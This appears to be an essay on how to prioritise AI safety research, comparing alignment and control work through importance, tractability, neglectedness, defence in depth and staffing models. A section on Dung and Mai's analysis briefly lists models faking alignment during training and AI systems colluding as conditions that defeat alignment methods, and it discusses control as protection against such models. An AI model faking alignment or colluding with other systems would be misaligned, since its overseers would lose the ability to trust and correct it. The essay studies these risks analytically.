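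A year later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still describes estimates of how researchers and computing power combine as ranging from weakest link to substitutes. Those estimates are for an industry with payrolls and chip prices, whereas the inputs to AI safety research, such as insight into how models generalise, have no price. Confident statements about the field's structure therefore probably rest more on judgement than on measurement.

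### When safeguards back each other up

So far every part has contributed to success. Safeguards work differently, because a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. If two independent layers of protection each fail 10% of the time, both fail together 1% of the time. Multiplying failure rates reverses the advice for a chain of conditions. Suppose that one layer fails half the time and the other 1% of the time, for a joint failure rate of 0.5%. Cutting the better layer's failure rate by half a percentage point halves the joint rate, while the same reduction in the worse layer's failure rate lowers the joint rate by only a hundredth.

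*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, describes three layers of protection: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving it. The reference entry *Defense in depth* explains that when the chances of a threat getting past each layer multiply, halving any one of them halves the total risk, however large or small that chance was. Proportional improvements are therefore again worth the same in every layer, which is a good argument against neglecting one altogether. But it doesn't support equal spending, because halving one chance may cost a hundred times as much as halving another.

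All of this assumes that the layers fail independently. If they share a weakness, that weakness can be the bottleneck. If two layers that each fail 10% of the time always fail on the same occasions, the second adds nothing. Partial overlap is more likely. Suppose some condition that defeats both layers occurs 2% of the time, and they otherwise fail independently, with each still failing 10% of the time overall. Both then fail together about 2.7% of the time. A third layer with the same weakness lowers the joint failure rate to 2.1%, and no number of further layers can bring it below 2%. Eliminating the shared condition would bring it down to 0.7% with just the two layers.

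### Do alignment methods fail together?

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked how far this applies to alignment. Researchers traditionally looked for one highly dependable solution, which they call the unitary model. Defence in depth now seems more prominent to them. OpenAI lists it as a core principle, Google DeepMind invokes it for misuse of AI, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has described his field as one layer of a larger defence. Dung and Mai also prefer it, because they doubt that any single method can be reliable enough. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten cases if their failures coincided perfectly.

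Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- developers refuse to accept the cost or loss of performance that the method involves;
- AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps;
- models begin pretending to be aligned early in their training;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas;
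- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

| Method | What the researchers do | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Train a model on people's ratings of its outputs | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Use ratings from an AI that follows written principles | 6 |
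| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Train a capable model under a less capable supervisor | 6 |
| Debate | Have two AIs argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Find and change a model's internal representation of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | Split hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, then train a stronger one on the results | 2 |
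| Scientist AI | Build an AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

The overlap in failure conditions is largest among the methods that are easiest to add to existing models. The same five conditions may defeat human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, so on this analysis a developer who uses all three is exposed to as many of them as one who uses human feedback alone. Debate and representation engineering are a much better combination, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. Dangerous generalisation threatens six of the seven methods, and Dung and Mai name it as one of the most pressing research areas.

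They conclude that researchers should often prefer a method with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with common weaknesses. Suppose, for example, that an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. If a new method fails 5% of the time, but only when the safeguard also fails, both fail together 5% of the time. If a less reliable method fails 30% of the time, independently of the safeguard, both fail together only 3% of the time. A method's marginal value therefore depends on which other methods are in use, and ranking methods by their individual reliability can put them in the wrong order.

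The table is weak evidence about whether the methods' failures are actually correlated. Dung and Mai filled it in by theoretical argument and call the exercise exploratory. Two methods that share a failure condition might still fail on different occasions when it holds, and methods that share none of the seven conditions might share one that the table omits. The count for iterated amplification may be too low, since Dung and Mai write that the AIs working on different pieces could deceive people or collude, but count neither against it. They also leave out monitoring and other protections that limit the harm from a misaligned system, though they consider these promising layers because they differ so much from the seven methods. Control is this kind of protection, and it is meant to work even on a model that pretends to be aligned, a condition that may defeat four of the seven methods.

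### Which structure AI safety has

AI safety probably has several of these structures at once. The total risk is roughly the sum of the risks from different dangers. Each danger causes harm only if several safeguards fail, so their probabilities of failure multiply, and each safeguard works only if several conditions hold.

Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time, and we add an independent one that works only if the three conditions from earlier all hold, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The new safeguard works only 8.1% of the time, so the joint failure rate falls only to 9.2%. Raising the weakest condition to 0.9 would lower the joint rate to 2.7%, so the people building that safeguard should look for its weakest condition, much as Wentworth advises. But adding a simpler safeguard that works half the time would lower the joint rate to 5% without anyone having to solve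 that condition.

Wentworth's program and Xu's list of small numbers are both sums, so the examples alone don't put them on opposite sides. They differ on how unequal the terms are and how easily researchers can reduce them. Greenblatt's view that many fields advance by small multiplicative gains fits the product case, where the same proportional progress on any factor is equally valuable. Wentworth's claim that other work is "approximately useless" requires something close to a weakest link, or a sum in which one term is both very large and fairly easy to reduce. Xu's comparison with a hedge fund, which wants loyal employees and also locks its files, treats alignment and control as backups for each other, and so assumes they don't usually fail together.

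The assumption may hold for some AI systems and not for others. Extreme or sudden gains in ability may cause at least four of Dung and Mai's seven methods to fail, and control researchers expect their own methods to stop working once AIs are somewhat smarter than people. Safeguards that are fairly independent for early transformative AI could therefore all fail at once for a superintelligence, and adding more of them would then achieve very little.

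## The epsilon fallacy: the argument against adding up small contributions

When Wentworth accused Xu of an epsilon fallacy, he was drawing on an essay he had published several years earlier. Its examples come from programming, genetics and energy, and he intended the argument to cover almost any problem with several causes. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Effort is limited, so time spent on one part of a problem is time not spent on another.
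2. In most real problems, a few causes produce most of the effect.
3. People can find those causes and do something about them.
4. So effort spent on the other causes is wasted, even if it does some good.

"Wasted" here means wasted compared with the alternative. The beginner who saved 0.3 seconds did make the program faster. The fallacy is to defend that saving without asking what the same working time would have achieved in the main step.

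Nobody in this debate disputes the first premise. The second and third are factual claims that could be true of some problems and false of others. The conclusion also assumes that the main causes respond to effort about as readily as the minor ones, which the premises don't quite establish.

### The defences he rejects

Wentworth lists several things people say in defence of small improvements. He accepts that they are true and thinks they miss the point.

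One defence of small contributions is that any positive change is worthwhile. This compares the work with doing nothing, when the person could have done something else. Another is that enough small changes will add up to something big. Perhaps they will, but the same total effort spent on the main cause would also add up, usually to more.

People also defend small contributions by pointing to the size of the problem, but size can't help anyone choose between two ways of working on the same problem, because it multiplies the value of both equally. This defence is especially tempting in AI safety, where lowering the chance of human extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point saves about 80,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. But if the same researchers could have lowered it by a hundredth of a point, they would have saved about 700,000 more.

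Wentworth applies the argument even to improvements that take almost no time to make. If saving the 0.3 seconds took two minutes, he thinks the programmer should probably have spent those two minutes timing each step. That is good advice if the programmer hasn't timed the program yet. But once they have, a two-minute fix that saves 0.3 seconds saves more per minute of work than a four-hour fix that saves 30 seconds.

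He also explains why intelligent people make the mistake. Telling hard-working people that their contribution is negligible sounds like an attack on them, so they and their friends look for reasons it matters. This seems plausible, but it can't show that any particular group has made the mistake, since people whose work really is valuable would defend it too.

### Height and the bell curve

Wentworth allows for exceptions, such as height. Many genes each have a slight effect on how tall a person is, so designing a genome for a very tall person would require many small changes. He thinks most problems are more like slow programs than like height, but he offers a test for spotting the exceptions. The sum of many small causes typically follows a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that people's heights follow, so finding one is a strong hint that the causes are many and small. He also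 applies the test to data that are normally distributed only after a transformation, such as taking the logarithm of stock prices.

Probability theory supports predicting a bell curve from many small independent causes, but a bell curve is weaker evidence that there are many such causes. Suppose runners' times over a course depend almost entirely on their fitness, and fitness follows a bell curve. The times will follow one too, although a single cause explains nearly all the variation. Fitness may have a hundred small causes, but whether that matters depends on whether a coach can improve fitness directly.

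A distribution also reflects only the causes that differ from case to case. If every child in a country eats equally badly, their heights will still form a bell curve, and better food might add more to every child's height than any of the genes that make their heights vary. And the test needs many cases, such as the heights of millions of people, but nobody has a comparable sample of AI catastrophes.

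### How far to trust the 80/20 rule

Wentworth cites the 80/20 rule, that 20% of causes account for 80% of effects, as evidence that concentrated causes are normal. He says the figures are only loosely right. Taken literally, they mean that the average cause in the top fifth has 16 times the effect of the average cause among the rest.

That is a good reason to look at the top fifth first, but it doesn't make the rest useless. A minor cause is the better target if the same effort would remove more than 16 times as large a share of it as of a major cause. On the 80,000 Hours scale, a factor of 16 is about 2.4 points, which counts as a close call. Differences in tractability and neglectedness can easily be that large.

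The top fifth may also contain many causes. Wentworth himself said in the comments that the rule doesn't require one approach to dominate everything else, and that cases where one does are just more memorable. If there are a hundred causes, the top fifth contains twenty, and "find the bottleneck" is then an odd description of the advice.

80/20 patterns in outcomes are also weak evidence about causes. Suppose a research project's output depends on seven independent factors, each equally likely to double it or halve it. The best fifth of projects will then produce about 81% of all the output, even though the seven factors matter equally and none of them is a bottleneck. By Wentworth's other test, this case resembles height, because the logarithm of output roughly follows a bell curve, so the same data would support both of his conclusions.

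His readers raised doubts. One thought the rule was too easy to support with whichever examples come to mind, and preferred to use it as a hypothesis. This reader thought people should look for a dominant cause because finding one is so valuable, and move on if they can't. Another thought the rule holds best where nobody has tried hard to improve things, because people who optimise a system take the large gains first, leaving only small ones. This may be why a famous British cycling coach could base his approach on pursuing every small improvement. Ten improvements of 10% each multiply to 2.6 times the original if they compound, but they often overlap, and small gains are hard to distinguish from luck.

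Even in software, the rule is less dependable than the essay implies. The computer scientist Lemire (2023) agrees that large bottlenecks exist. The video game *GTA Online*, for example, took very long to start because of how it loaded one file, and fixing that made it start much faster. But Lemire denies that fixing a few such faults is enough to make software fast. He argues that the overall design matters most, and programmers can't time a design the way they can time a single step.

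Cook (2009), in *Four reasons we don't apply the 80/20 rule*, is more favourable to the rule but thinks people's intuitions about what is most productive are usually wrong. He recommends collecting data repeatedly, because the world changes and people get stuck doing what used to work best.

LessWrong users also discuss the "salt in pasta water" fallacy, a similar but milder mistake than the epsilon fallacy. Salt raises the boiling point of water, but far too little to make pasta cook noticeably faster. People who commit this fallacy treat a real effect as a large one, whereas people who commit the epsilon fallacy may know exactly how small the effect is and still forget the alternative.

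### The carbon wedges

Wentworth's main example from outside programming is the "wedge" approach to climate change, which combines many measures to cut carbon emissions, such as solar, wind and nuclear power and more efficient engines. No single measure cuts emissions enough, but together they are supposed to.

He thought the record showed otherwise. US emissions from electricity generation had fallen considerably over the previous decade, and he credited practically all of the fall to natural gas. New drilling methods, including fracking, had made gas cheap enough to compete with coal, and gas emits about half as much carbon for the same energy. Thousands of academics had worked on solar panels for decades with barely any effect on emissions. He granted that solar might matter one day, but predicted that "one wedge will end up a lot more effective than all others combined".

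A commenter checked this against figures from the US Energy Information Administration, which showed that emissions from power generation fell by 28% between 2005 and 2017. Switching between fossil fuels explained only about half of the decrease that was not due to slower growth in demand. Wentworth agreed that, on these numbers, gas was not "a lot more effective" than everything else combined, but maintained that it was still ahead. He also accepted that a couple of the essay's statements were wrong, though he thought each contained some truth.

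Demand is a large factor to leave out. EIA's *Carbon dioxide emissions from the U.S. power sector have declined 28%* (2018) estimated that emissions in 2017 would have been 654 million tonnes higher if demand had kept growing at its earlier rate, and another 645 million tonnes higher if the fuel mix had also stayed the same. Slower demand growth therefore reduced emissions about as much as all the changes in fuel combined, and the switch to gas accounts for only about a quarter of the total reduction.

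Even these shares are partly a matter of convention. Emissions are the amount of electricity people use multiplied by the carbon each unit produces, so the benefit of using less depends on how dirty the electricity is. At the earlier growth rate, people would have used about 27% more electricity in 2017. With the 2017 fuel mix, that would have added about 470 million tonnes of emissions. This is less than EIA's figure, so EIA seems to have used the dirtier mix of 2005 for the extra electricity. Using the 2017 mix lowers demand's share from a half to 36% and raises gas's share to about a third. A rule about the top 20% of causes requires a single right answer to how much each cause contributed, and there may not be one when the causes are multiplied together.

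A later calculation fits Wentworth's prediction better. EIA's *Electric power sector CO2 emissions drop as generation mix shifts from coal* (2021), which left out demand, attributed 65% of the fall in emissions from 2005 to 2019 to the switch from coal to gas and 30% to renewables. On that accounting, one wedge achieved nearly twice as much as all the others combined, which is roughly what he predicted, though well short of "practically all".

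### Gas, wind and solar up to 2025

The switch to gas has done much less since then. In 2024, power companies generated 22 terawatt-hours (TWh) less from coal but 59 TWh more from gas. According to EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions*, emissions from coal fell by 24 million tonnes and those from gas rose by 31 million. Gas reduces emissions when it replaces coal but adds to them when it meets new demand.

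In 2025 the switch partly reversed. Gas prices rose by 58%, as Canary Media, a clean-energy news site, reported, and coal recovered some of the market. The changes for that year come from EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026):

| Source | Change in generation | Percentage change | Change in emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | +85 TWh | +13% | +78 |
| Natural gas | −64 TWh | −4% | −23 |
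| Solar | +75 TWh | +34% | 0 |
| Wind | +12 TWh | +3% | 0 |

The sector's emissions rose by 4%, to 1,485 million tonnes. If fossil fuel plants had supplied the extra wind and solar power, emissions would have risen by roughly another 39 million tonnes (all gas) to 89 million (all coal). One bad year for gas doesn't establish a trend, and Greentech Lead's *EIA Forecasts U.S. Energy-Related CO2 Emissions to Fall in 2026* reported a forecast that coal would decline again and renewables would expand. But the technology Wentworth used as his example of a negligible contribution supplied well over half of the growth in US electricity generation in 2025.

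The wedges can be roughly compared over the whole period. Gas generated 19% of US electricity in 2005, and zero-carbon sources generated about 29%. Rhodium Group, a research firm, puts the 2025 shares at 40% and 42%. By EIA's figures for 2019, replacing coal with gas avoids about 57% of the carbon, while replacing it with wind or solar avoids all of it. If every percentage point gained came from coal, the 21 points that gas gained cut emissions as much as removing 12 points of coal outright, and the 13 points that zero-carbon sources gained cut them as much as removing 13.

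So the two contributed about equally over twenty years. From 2019 to 2025, zero-carbon sources contributed three to four times as much as gas, but that ratio depends heavily on the end date. If the comparison stops in 2024, before gas lost nearly three points in a year, the two are about level over the shorter period too. The method EIA used in 2021 is more favourable to gas and would probably still put it ahead. Gas is also still the largest wedge if wind and solar are counted separately. None of these comparisons supports the prediction that one wedge would do a lot more than all the others combined.

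Switching from coal to gas could also cut emissions only so far. If power companies had replaced every coal plant in 2005 with a modern gas plant, the sector's emissions would have fallen by about half at most. By 2025, on the same rough figures, gas plants emitted about as much as the remaining coal plants did. Solar's contribution was tiny next to the large one from gas, but its limit was much higher, which a ranking of the wedges by what they had achieved by 2017 could not have shown. Cook's advice to collect data more than once applies here, though new data would only have shown the change as it happened.

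The data also don't show where extra effort would have done the most good, which is what matters for opportunity cost. EIA's 2018 analysis attributed the move to gas largely to the market, because gas was plentiful and cheap, and the growth of renewables largely to state policies and federal tax incentives. If gas was going to displace coal anyway, one more campaigner for gas might have changed very little, even though gas was contributing more than any other wedge. This is a problem for the argument as well as the example, because a cause can produce most of an effect and still be a poor place to put more effort. Whether solar researchers should have changed field is a harder question, since it also depends on their skills.

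### The same mistake in reverse

Xu replied to Wentworth that people can commit the epsilon fallacy "in both directions", since someone can also defend work by saying that the problem is enormous. That defence also ignores how much the work would reduce the problem compared with the best alternative. A problem's size limits how much good anyone can do by working on it, but researchers who can't reduce it at all do no good.

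US emissions show that size alone is a poor basis for choosing what to work on. Transport is now the country's largest source of energy-related carbon dioxide, at 1,871 million tonnes in 2025. Its emissions have risen by about 3.5% since 2021, partly because travel has recovered from the pandemic, while those of the smaller power sector have fallen by about 4%. Someone who chose a sector by size would choose transport. That might be the right choice if a neglected policy could cut transport emissions quickly, but the sector's size is no evidence that such a policy exists.

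The example of the slow program makes it easy to overlook the reverse mistake. Nobody has tried to speed the program up yet, so its longest step probably has some easy savings. In a problem that many people have already worked on, the largest remaining part may be the largest because none of them could reduce it. This complements the commenter's point about optimised systems and suggests that the essay's advice works best early on, when few people have worked on the problem.

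*The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a short LessWrong post, describes a similar pair of errors. The first is to think that climbing Mount Everest is a good start on a trip to the moon. The climber gets about 0.002% of the way there, but more climbing will never cover the rest. This differs from the 0.3 seconds because the problem is the limit on how far climbing can take you, not the size of the step. As with gas, a large step can have the same problem. The opposite error is to work ineffectually on the real problem when work on neighbouring problems, even some that might turn out to be pointless, would make its key parts visible and tractable. An example would be trying to design a moon rocket before anyone understood combustion.

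## Does importance outweigh tractability and neglectedness?

In a comment on Xu's post, Wentworth wrote that "importance is the most important" of the three factors. This can't be literally true in the ITN formula, because doubling any one factor doubles the product. He may have meant that problems differ more in importance than in the other two factors, so importance usually settles which of two problems is better to work on. Or he may have meant that importance is easier to judge than tractability or neglectedness. A third possibility is that he saw importance as a threshold, which a problem should meet before anyone asks whether the problem is tractable or neglected.

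### How much each factor varies

80,000 Hours' scoring tables support the idea that importance varies most. The importance scores run from saving three lives to eliminating the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics, a range of about eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Neglectedness covers six, from problems that receive $100 billion a year to those that receive $100,000. Tractability covers four, from problems where doubling the effort would solve 100% of the problem to those where it would solve 0.01%.

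If problems were spread evenly across these ranges and the three factors were unrelated, importance would account for 55% of the variation in marginal value on a logarithmic scale, neglectedness for 31% and tractability for 14%. Someone who compared two such problems by importance alone would choose the one with the higher marginal value about 77% of the time.

Thomas Kwa argues that even four orders of magnitude is too wide a range for tractability. His essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) responds to people who agree that one cause is 300 times as important as another, but suggest that it might be 100 times less tractable and so deserve only three times the resources. Kwa thinks this suggestion is a much stronger claim than it sounds.

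Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if the effort on it doubles. A problem ten times less tractable would have a 1% chance per doubling, so it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, to reach 10%. Kwa expects humanity to do much better than that on most problems that can be solved at all, such as starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, which was then an open problem. A single doubling would more or less solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but people rarely find such problems that are also reasonably important. Tractability therefore varies by a factor of about 100, though Kwa allows for two to three orders of magnitude in practice. If it varies by two, importance would account for 62% of the variation.

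The argument assumes logarithmic returns, and Kwa lists exceptions. The cost of clearing a huge pile of rubbish from a garden is roughly proportional to the amount of rubbish, so if hardly any money has been spent, doubling it solves very little of the problem. One of his readers gave the example of a COVID vaccine. Going from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for distributing a vaccine to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a large difference. Another reader suspected that tractability looks similar across problems partly because people define problems as things that are mostly unsolved but not too vast for anyone to make noticeable progress on.

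### Importance depends on where the boundaries are

A third reader's objection is harder to answer for anyone who ranks problems by importance. Suppose an AI safety researcher will solve alignment after 20 years of work. Today the researcher is working on both "solve alignment" and "solve whatever will be solved by tomorrow". The person, the actions and the marginal value are the same for both problems, but solving alignment is hugely more important, so it must be correspondingly less tractable.

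People can exploit this, perhaps without noticing. Suppose a charity plans to vaccinate 100 people, and someone redefines the problem to include another 100,000 who live in a war zone and are almost impossible to reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold. Nobody was helping the extra people, so neglectedness barely changes. If the charity then applies Kwa's result and assumes that tractability has fallen by a factor of 100 at most, the problem looks at least ten times better, although the next vaccine goes to the same person. Comparing the importance of a problem as wide as "solve alignment" with that of a narrow project in control has a similar flaw, unless we let the tractability estimate fall as far as it needs to.

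The range of eight orders of magnitude also comes from comparing problems as different as teachers' paperwork and nuclear war. Researchers choosing between parts of AI safety face a smaller range. Suppose that completely solving any part worth considering would remove between 0.5 and 50 percentage points of risk. Importance then spans two orders of magnitude, the same as Kwa's range for tractability and about the same as the range of head counts in Arb Research's estimates. Each factor would account for a third of the variation, and choosing by importance alone or by neglectedness alone would be right about 70% of the time.

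### Important problems may be crowded

These percentages also depend on the factors being unrelated, which is doubtful, because people are more likely to work on a problem if they think it is important. If the number of people on each problem is exactly proportional to its importance, importance and neglectedness cancel out. A problem 100 times as important as another then has 100 times as many people, so importance doesn't help decide where the next person should go. If staff numbers grow only with the square root of importance, the next person does only 10 times as much good on the more important problem as on the other.

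*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* uses the same reasoning against neglectedness. Better-funded causes tend to be more important, so marginal impact rises with neglectedness more slowly than diminishing returns alone would imply. The more that other funders share a donor's values, the weaker the relationship between neglectedness and marginal impact, and in the extreme case it disappears. Neglectedness could be defended by comparing only causes of similar importance and tractability. Importance could likewise be defended by comparing only equally crowded problems, but that would make importance one factor among three again.

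Importance is most useful as a guide when other people ignore it. 80,000 Hours cites an argument that someone who cares about a problem X times as much as the average person should expect X times as much impact, by their own values, from working on it. The reasoning is that others will have left good opportunities untaken. This works well for comparing AI safety with other causes, but less well within the field, where most people want roughly the same thing.

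Wentworth, however, thinks that alignment researchers mostly avoid the important parts, and in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* he calls this by far their most common way of failing. He says some propose to leave the hard parts to a future AI, some argue that there isn't time to solve them, and others go into field-building and hope somebody else will solve them. He admits that these aren't the most charitable summaries. If he is right, the important parts are also the neglected ones, so ranking by importance is good advice, but Xu's rule would lead to the same choices.

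Wentworth gives two examples of the hard parts he thought people were avoiding: understanding agency better in general, and understanding what goes on inside "the magic black boxes", meaning neural networks. Arb Research estimates that by 2025 at least 150 people were already studying the inner workings of networks, which counts against his view. He might reply that much of this work avoids the hard part of interpretability too, but people do seem to have moved towards at least one of the problems he named.

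### Problems that nobody can attack

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, used the word "important" to include tractability. Kwa quotes him as saying that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity while he was there, though solving any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. Hamming's reason was that "they are not important problems because we do not have an attack".

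In ITN terms, these problems are enormously important but almost intractable, and Kwa treats them as exceptions to his hundredfold range. The laws of physics may forbid teleportation. Even if they allow it, nobody knows where to begin, and someone who wants to work on it might do best to study an area of physics that could lead to a new theory. Kwa thinks this indirect route is unlikely to work.

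Hamming is also well known for asking colleagues why they weren't working on the most important problems in their field, and on LessWrong a "Hamming problem" usually means one of those. Wentworth tells alignment researchers to tackle the Hamming problems, but he also says that a problem that seems pretty solvable probably isn't one of the hard parts. This is nearly the opposite of requiring a way to attack the problem, and following both pieces of advice literally might rule out every problem.

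The two are compatible if a problem can seem very hard and still offer somewhere to start. Wentworth's work on natural latents is such a start, whether or not it succeeds. The two conflict when a problem offers nowhere to start, and some people have said this of alignment. One of Kwa's readers recalled Rob Bensinger's summary that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem. If that is correct, another hundred people working directly on it might add very little, however important it is. They might do better to look for an angle of attack, or to work on something else until one appears.

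One of Wentworth's readers asked what to do if a hard part is impossible, and suggested trying to prove that it is. In theoretical computer science, such proofs often show only that the problem needs a slightly different formulation, so a researcher who finds one has still made progress.

### Which factor is easiest to judge

Another defence of putting importance first, that people can judge it more reliably than the other factors, is more plausible for tractability than for neglectedness. 80,000 Hours says tractability is typically the hardest of the three to score because it involves predicting the future. Neglectedness is usually the easiest because it mostly involves counting people and money, although the count for control research was uncertain by a factor of ten.

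Importance is harder to estimate than things that can be counted. To compare problems of different kinds, 80,000 Hours must decide, for example, how much economic growth is worth as much as a year of healthy life, and it describes these trade-offs as extremely uncertain. Within AI safety, researchers can at least measure every part of the problem by how much risk it contributes. But that requires a view of which failures are likely, which is one of the things they disagree about most.

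An unreliable estimate deserves less weight. Suppose that areas of AI safety typically differ from the average area by a factor of 3 in importance, that people's estimates of importance are typically off by a factor of 10, and that both the differences and the errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale. If one area is estimated to be 100 times as important as another, the best guess at the real ratio is only about 2.3. If head counts vary as much between areas but estimates of them are typically off by a factor of only 1.5, an estimated tenfold difference in head count corresponds to a real one of about 7.6. The tenfold estimate for head count should therefore affect the decision more than the hundredfold estimate for importance.

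These figures are invented, and someone with unusually good judgement about importance, as Wentworth presumably thinks he has, needs less of a correction. Still, the example shows that a factor can vary a great deal and be a poor guide if people's guesses about it vary even more.

### Importance as a threshold

Wentworth complained that Xu had called control tractable and neglected but not important. This complaint perhaps best fits the idea that importance is a threshold, so a problem that doesn't matter isn't worth prioritising however tractable and neglected it is.

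*A cause can be too neglected* points out that people do use the framework this way. It distinguishes the formal version, which multiplies the three factors, from an informal one that works best for ruling causes out, where someone says a cause isn't a top priority because it lacks one or more of the three. But any factor can be used to rule a cause out. Hamming's criterion is a threshold for tractability, and people who dismiss a cause because others already work on it are using a threshold for neglectedness.

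A threshold for importance has one advantage over the others because importance strictly limits what everyone working on a problem can achieve together. If a complete solution would remove 0.1 percentage points of risk, no number of people working on it can remove more. A field deciding where to send hundreds of people should therefore reject very small problems without looking further.

The ceiling rarely matters for one person. Someone who would remove 0.005 points by working on a major danger might remove 0.01 by working on this small one, which is still only a tenth of the 0.1 ceiling. Rejecting the small problem as unimportant would halve what that person achieves. So whether importance works as a threshold depends on how many people are choosing.

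### A thousand people on a bottleneck

Wentworth compared a thousand people working on a bottleneck with long odds of success to a thousand making steady progress on a neglected issue. He gave no figures for the odds or the progress, but it is easy to try some.

Suppose that solving the bottleneck would remove 50 percentage points of risk and that each person has an independent 0.01% chance of solving it. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

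1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%,

so together they remove about 4.8 points in expectation. The thousand people on the neglected issue do better only if they remove more than about 0.0048 points each. The answer is sensitive to the chance of success, which nobody knows:

| Chance per person | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected reduction in risk (points) | Break-even per person elsewhere (points) |
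|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1.0% | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 4.8 | 0.0048 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 31.6 | 0.032 |

The middle row is a plausible guess. If the thousand people double the effort on the bottleneck, Kwa's baseline would give them a 10% chance. But that baseline is for problems somebody can attack, and even the top row may be too optimistic for a problem nobody can attack.

Work on the neglected issue can't remove more risk than the issue contributes, which helps Wentworth here. If the issue contributes only 3 points, a thousand people can't beat the bottleneck's 4.8 by working on it, however tractable it is. With a hundred people, the bottleneck is worth about 0.5 points in expectation, and they could match that by solving a sixth of the neglected issue. One person would need to solve only a six-hundredth of it. The result of Wentworth's example therefore depends largely on his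 choice of a thousand people.

So does the assumption that their chances are independent. Suppose instead that all thousand follow the same approach, which has a 1% chance of being sound, and that each of them has a 1% chance of success if it is. Each person's overall chance is still 0.01%, but the group's chance is only about 1%, because somebody will almost certainly succeed if the approach is sound and nobody will if it is mistaken. The group's expected contribution therefore falls from 4.8 points to 0.5. The first hundred people provide 0.32 of that, so the other nine hundred add only about 0.0002 points each. If the approach had a 10% chance of being sound, and each person had a 0.1% chance of success if it was, the group would be worth about 3.2 points.

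People making steady progress can share a mistake too, for example if the neglected issue they work on turns out not to matter. But they don't need a breakthrough, so they gain less from trying different things. Wentworth's claim is most plausible when the people working on the bottleneck disagree about how to solve it. A funder who accepts the claim should probably fund ten approaches with a hundred people each before funding a thousand people on the one that looks best.

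### The field's shares and the next researcher

A field doesn't have to send everyone to the same place. Suppose that 1,000 researchers are to divide themselves between two problems with logarithmic returns, and that importance multiplied by tractability is four times as high for the larger problem. With *x* people on the larger problem and *y* on the smaller, the total good is, up to a constant,

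4 ln *x* + ln *y*.

One more person adds 4/*x* on the larger problem and 1/*y* on the smaller. These are equal when *x* is four times *y*, so the best split is 800 to 200.

| People on larger problem | People on smaller problem | Good done by the next person on the smaller problem, relative to the larger |
|---|---|---|
| 950 | 50 | 4.75 |
| 900 | 100 | 2.25 |
| 850 | 150 | 1.42 |
| 800 | 200 | 1 |
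| 500 | 500 | 0.25 |

With researchers split 950 to 50, the larger problem deserves most of the field, and the next researcher should still work on the smaller one. These claims are compatible because the first is about how the whole field should be divided and the second is about where one more person should go. 80,000 Hours makes a similar distinction in its "portfolio approach", in which a group first works out its ideal allocation and then which way the present allocation should move.

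With logarithmic returns, the best split of people between problems doesn't depend on neglectedness. Each problem's share depends only on its importance times its tractability, and mostly on its importance if tractability varies as little as Kwa thinks. Neglectedness matters when the field isn't at the best split, because the next person can use it to see which problem has too few people. This seems the most charitable reading of Wentworth's ranking of the factors, although his phrase "on current margins" shows that he was also making a claim about the next person.

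The same calculation applies to Xu's even split between alignment and control. If importance times tractability is four times as high for alignment, control should get 20% of the researchers, which happens to match Greenblatt's guess for the narrower kind of control research. An even split would then be worse for the field than having 950 people on alignment and 50 on control. But with 950 and 50, the next person should still go to control unless importance times tractability is more than 19 times as high for alignment.

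All this depends on how fast returns diminish. Suppose that the good done on each problem grows with the square root of its staff, and that one more person still does four times as much good on the larger problem when the staffs are equal. The best split is then about 941 to 59. A split of 950 to 50 would be almost right, and the next person would do only 9% more good on the smaller problem. Two people could agree on the factor of four and still give opposite advice, because they disagree about how quickly a large field runs out of good ideas.

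### What to do with existing skills

So far we have assumed that every researcher is equally good at both problems. In the comments on his epsilon fallacy essay, Wentworth guessed that people should give almost no weight to the skills they already have. He said people seldom choose their skills strategically, so those skills are mostly a sunk cost, which can't be recovered and shouldn't influence later decisions. He added that he was still thinking about it.

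Wentworth was answering a reader who had defended the scientists who worked on solar panels. Most of them were presumably experts in semiconductors and silicon, and the reader doubted that they would have been much use to companies drilling for gas. Much of their work also came before anyone had good reason to think that fracking would be effective and politically acceptable. The reader suspected that no principle the scientists could have followed at the time would have led them to something better. Wentworth agreed about the timing, but thought that other technologies, such as solar thermal power and thorium reactors, had looked at least as promising and received far less research. In his view, academics choose research topics based on what they know how to study.

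He is probably right about how most people acquire their skills, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A physicist can't get back the years spent learning about silicon, but can still use that knowledge next year, even if they acquired it by luck.

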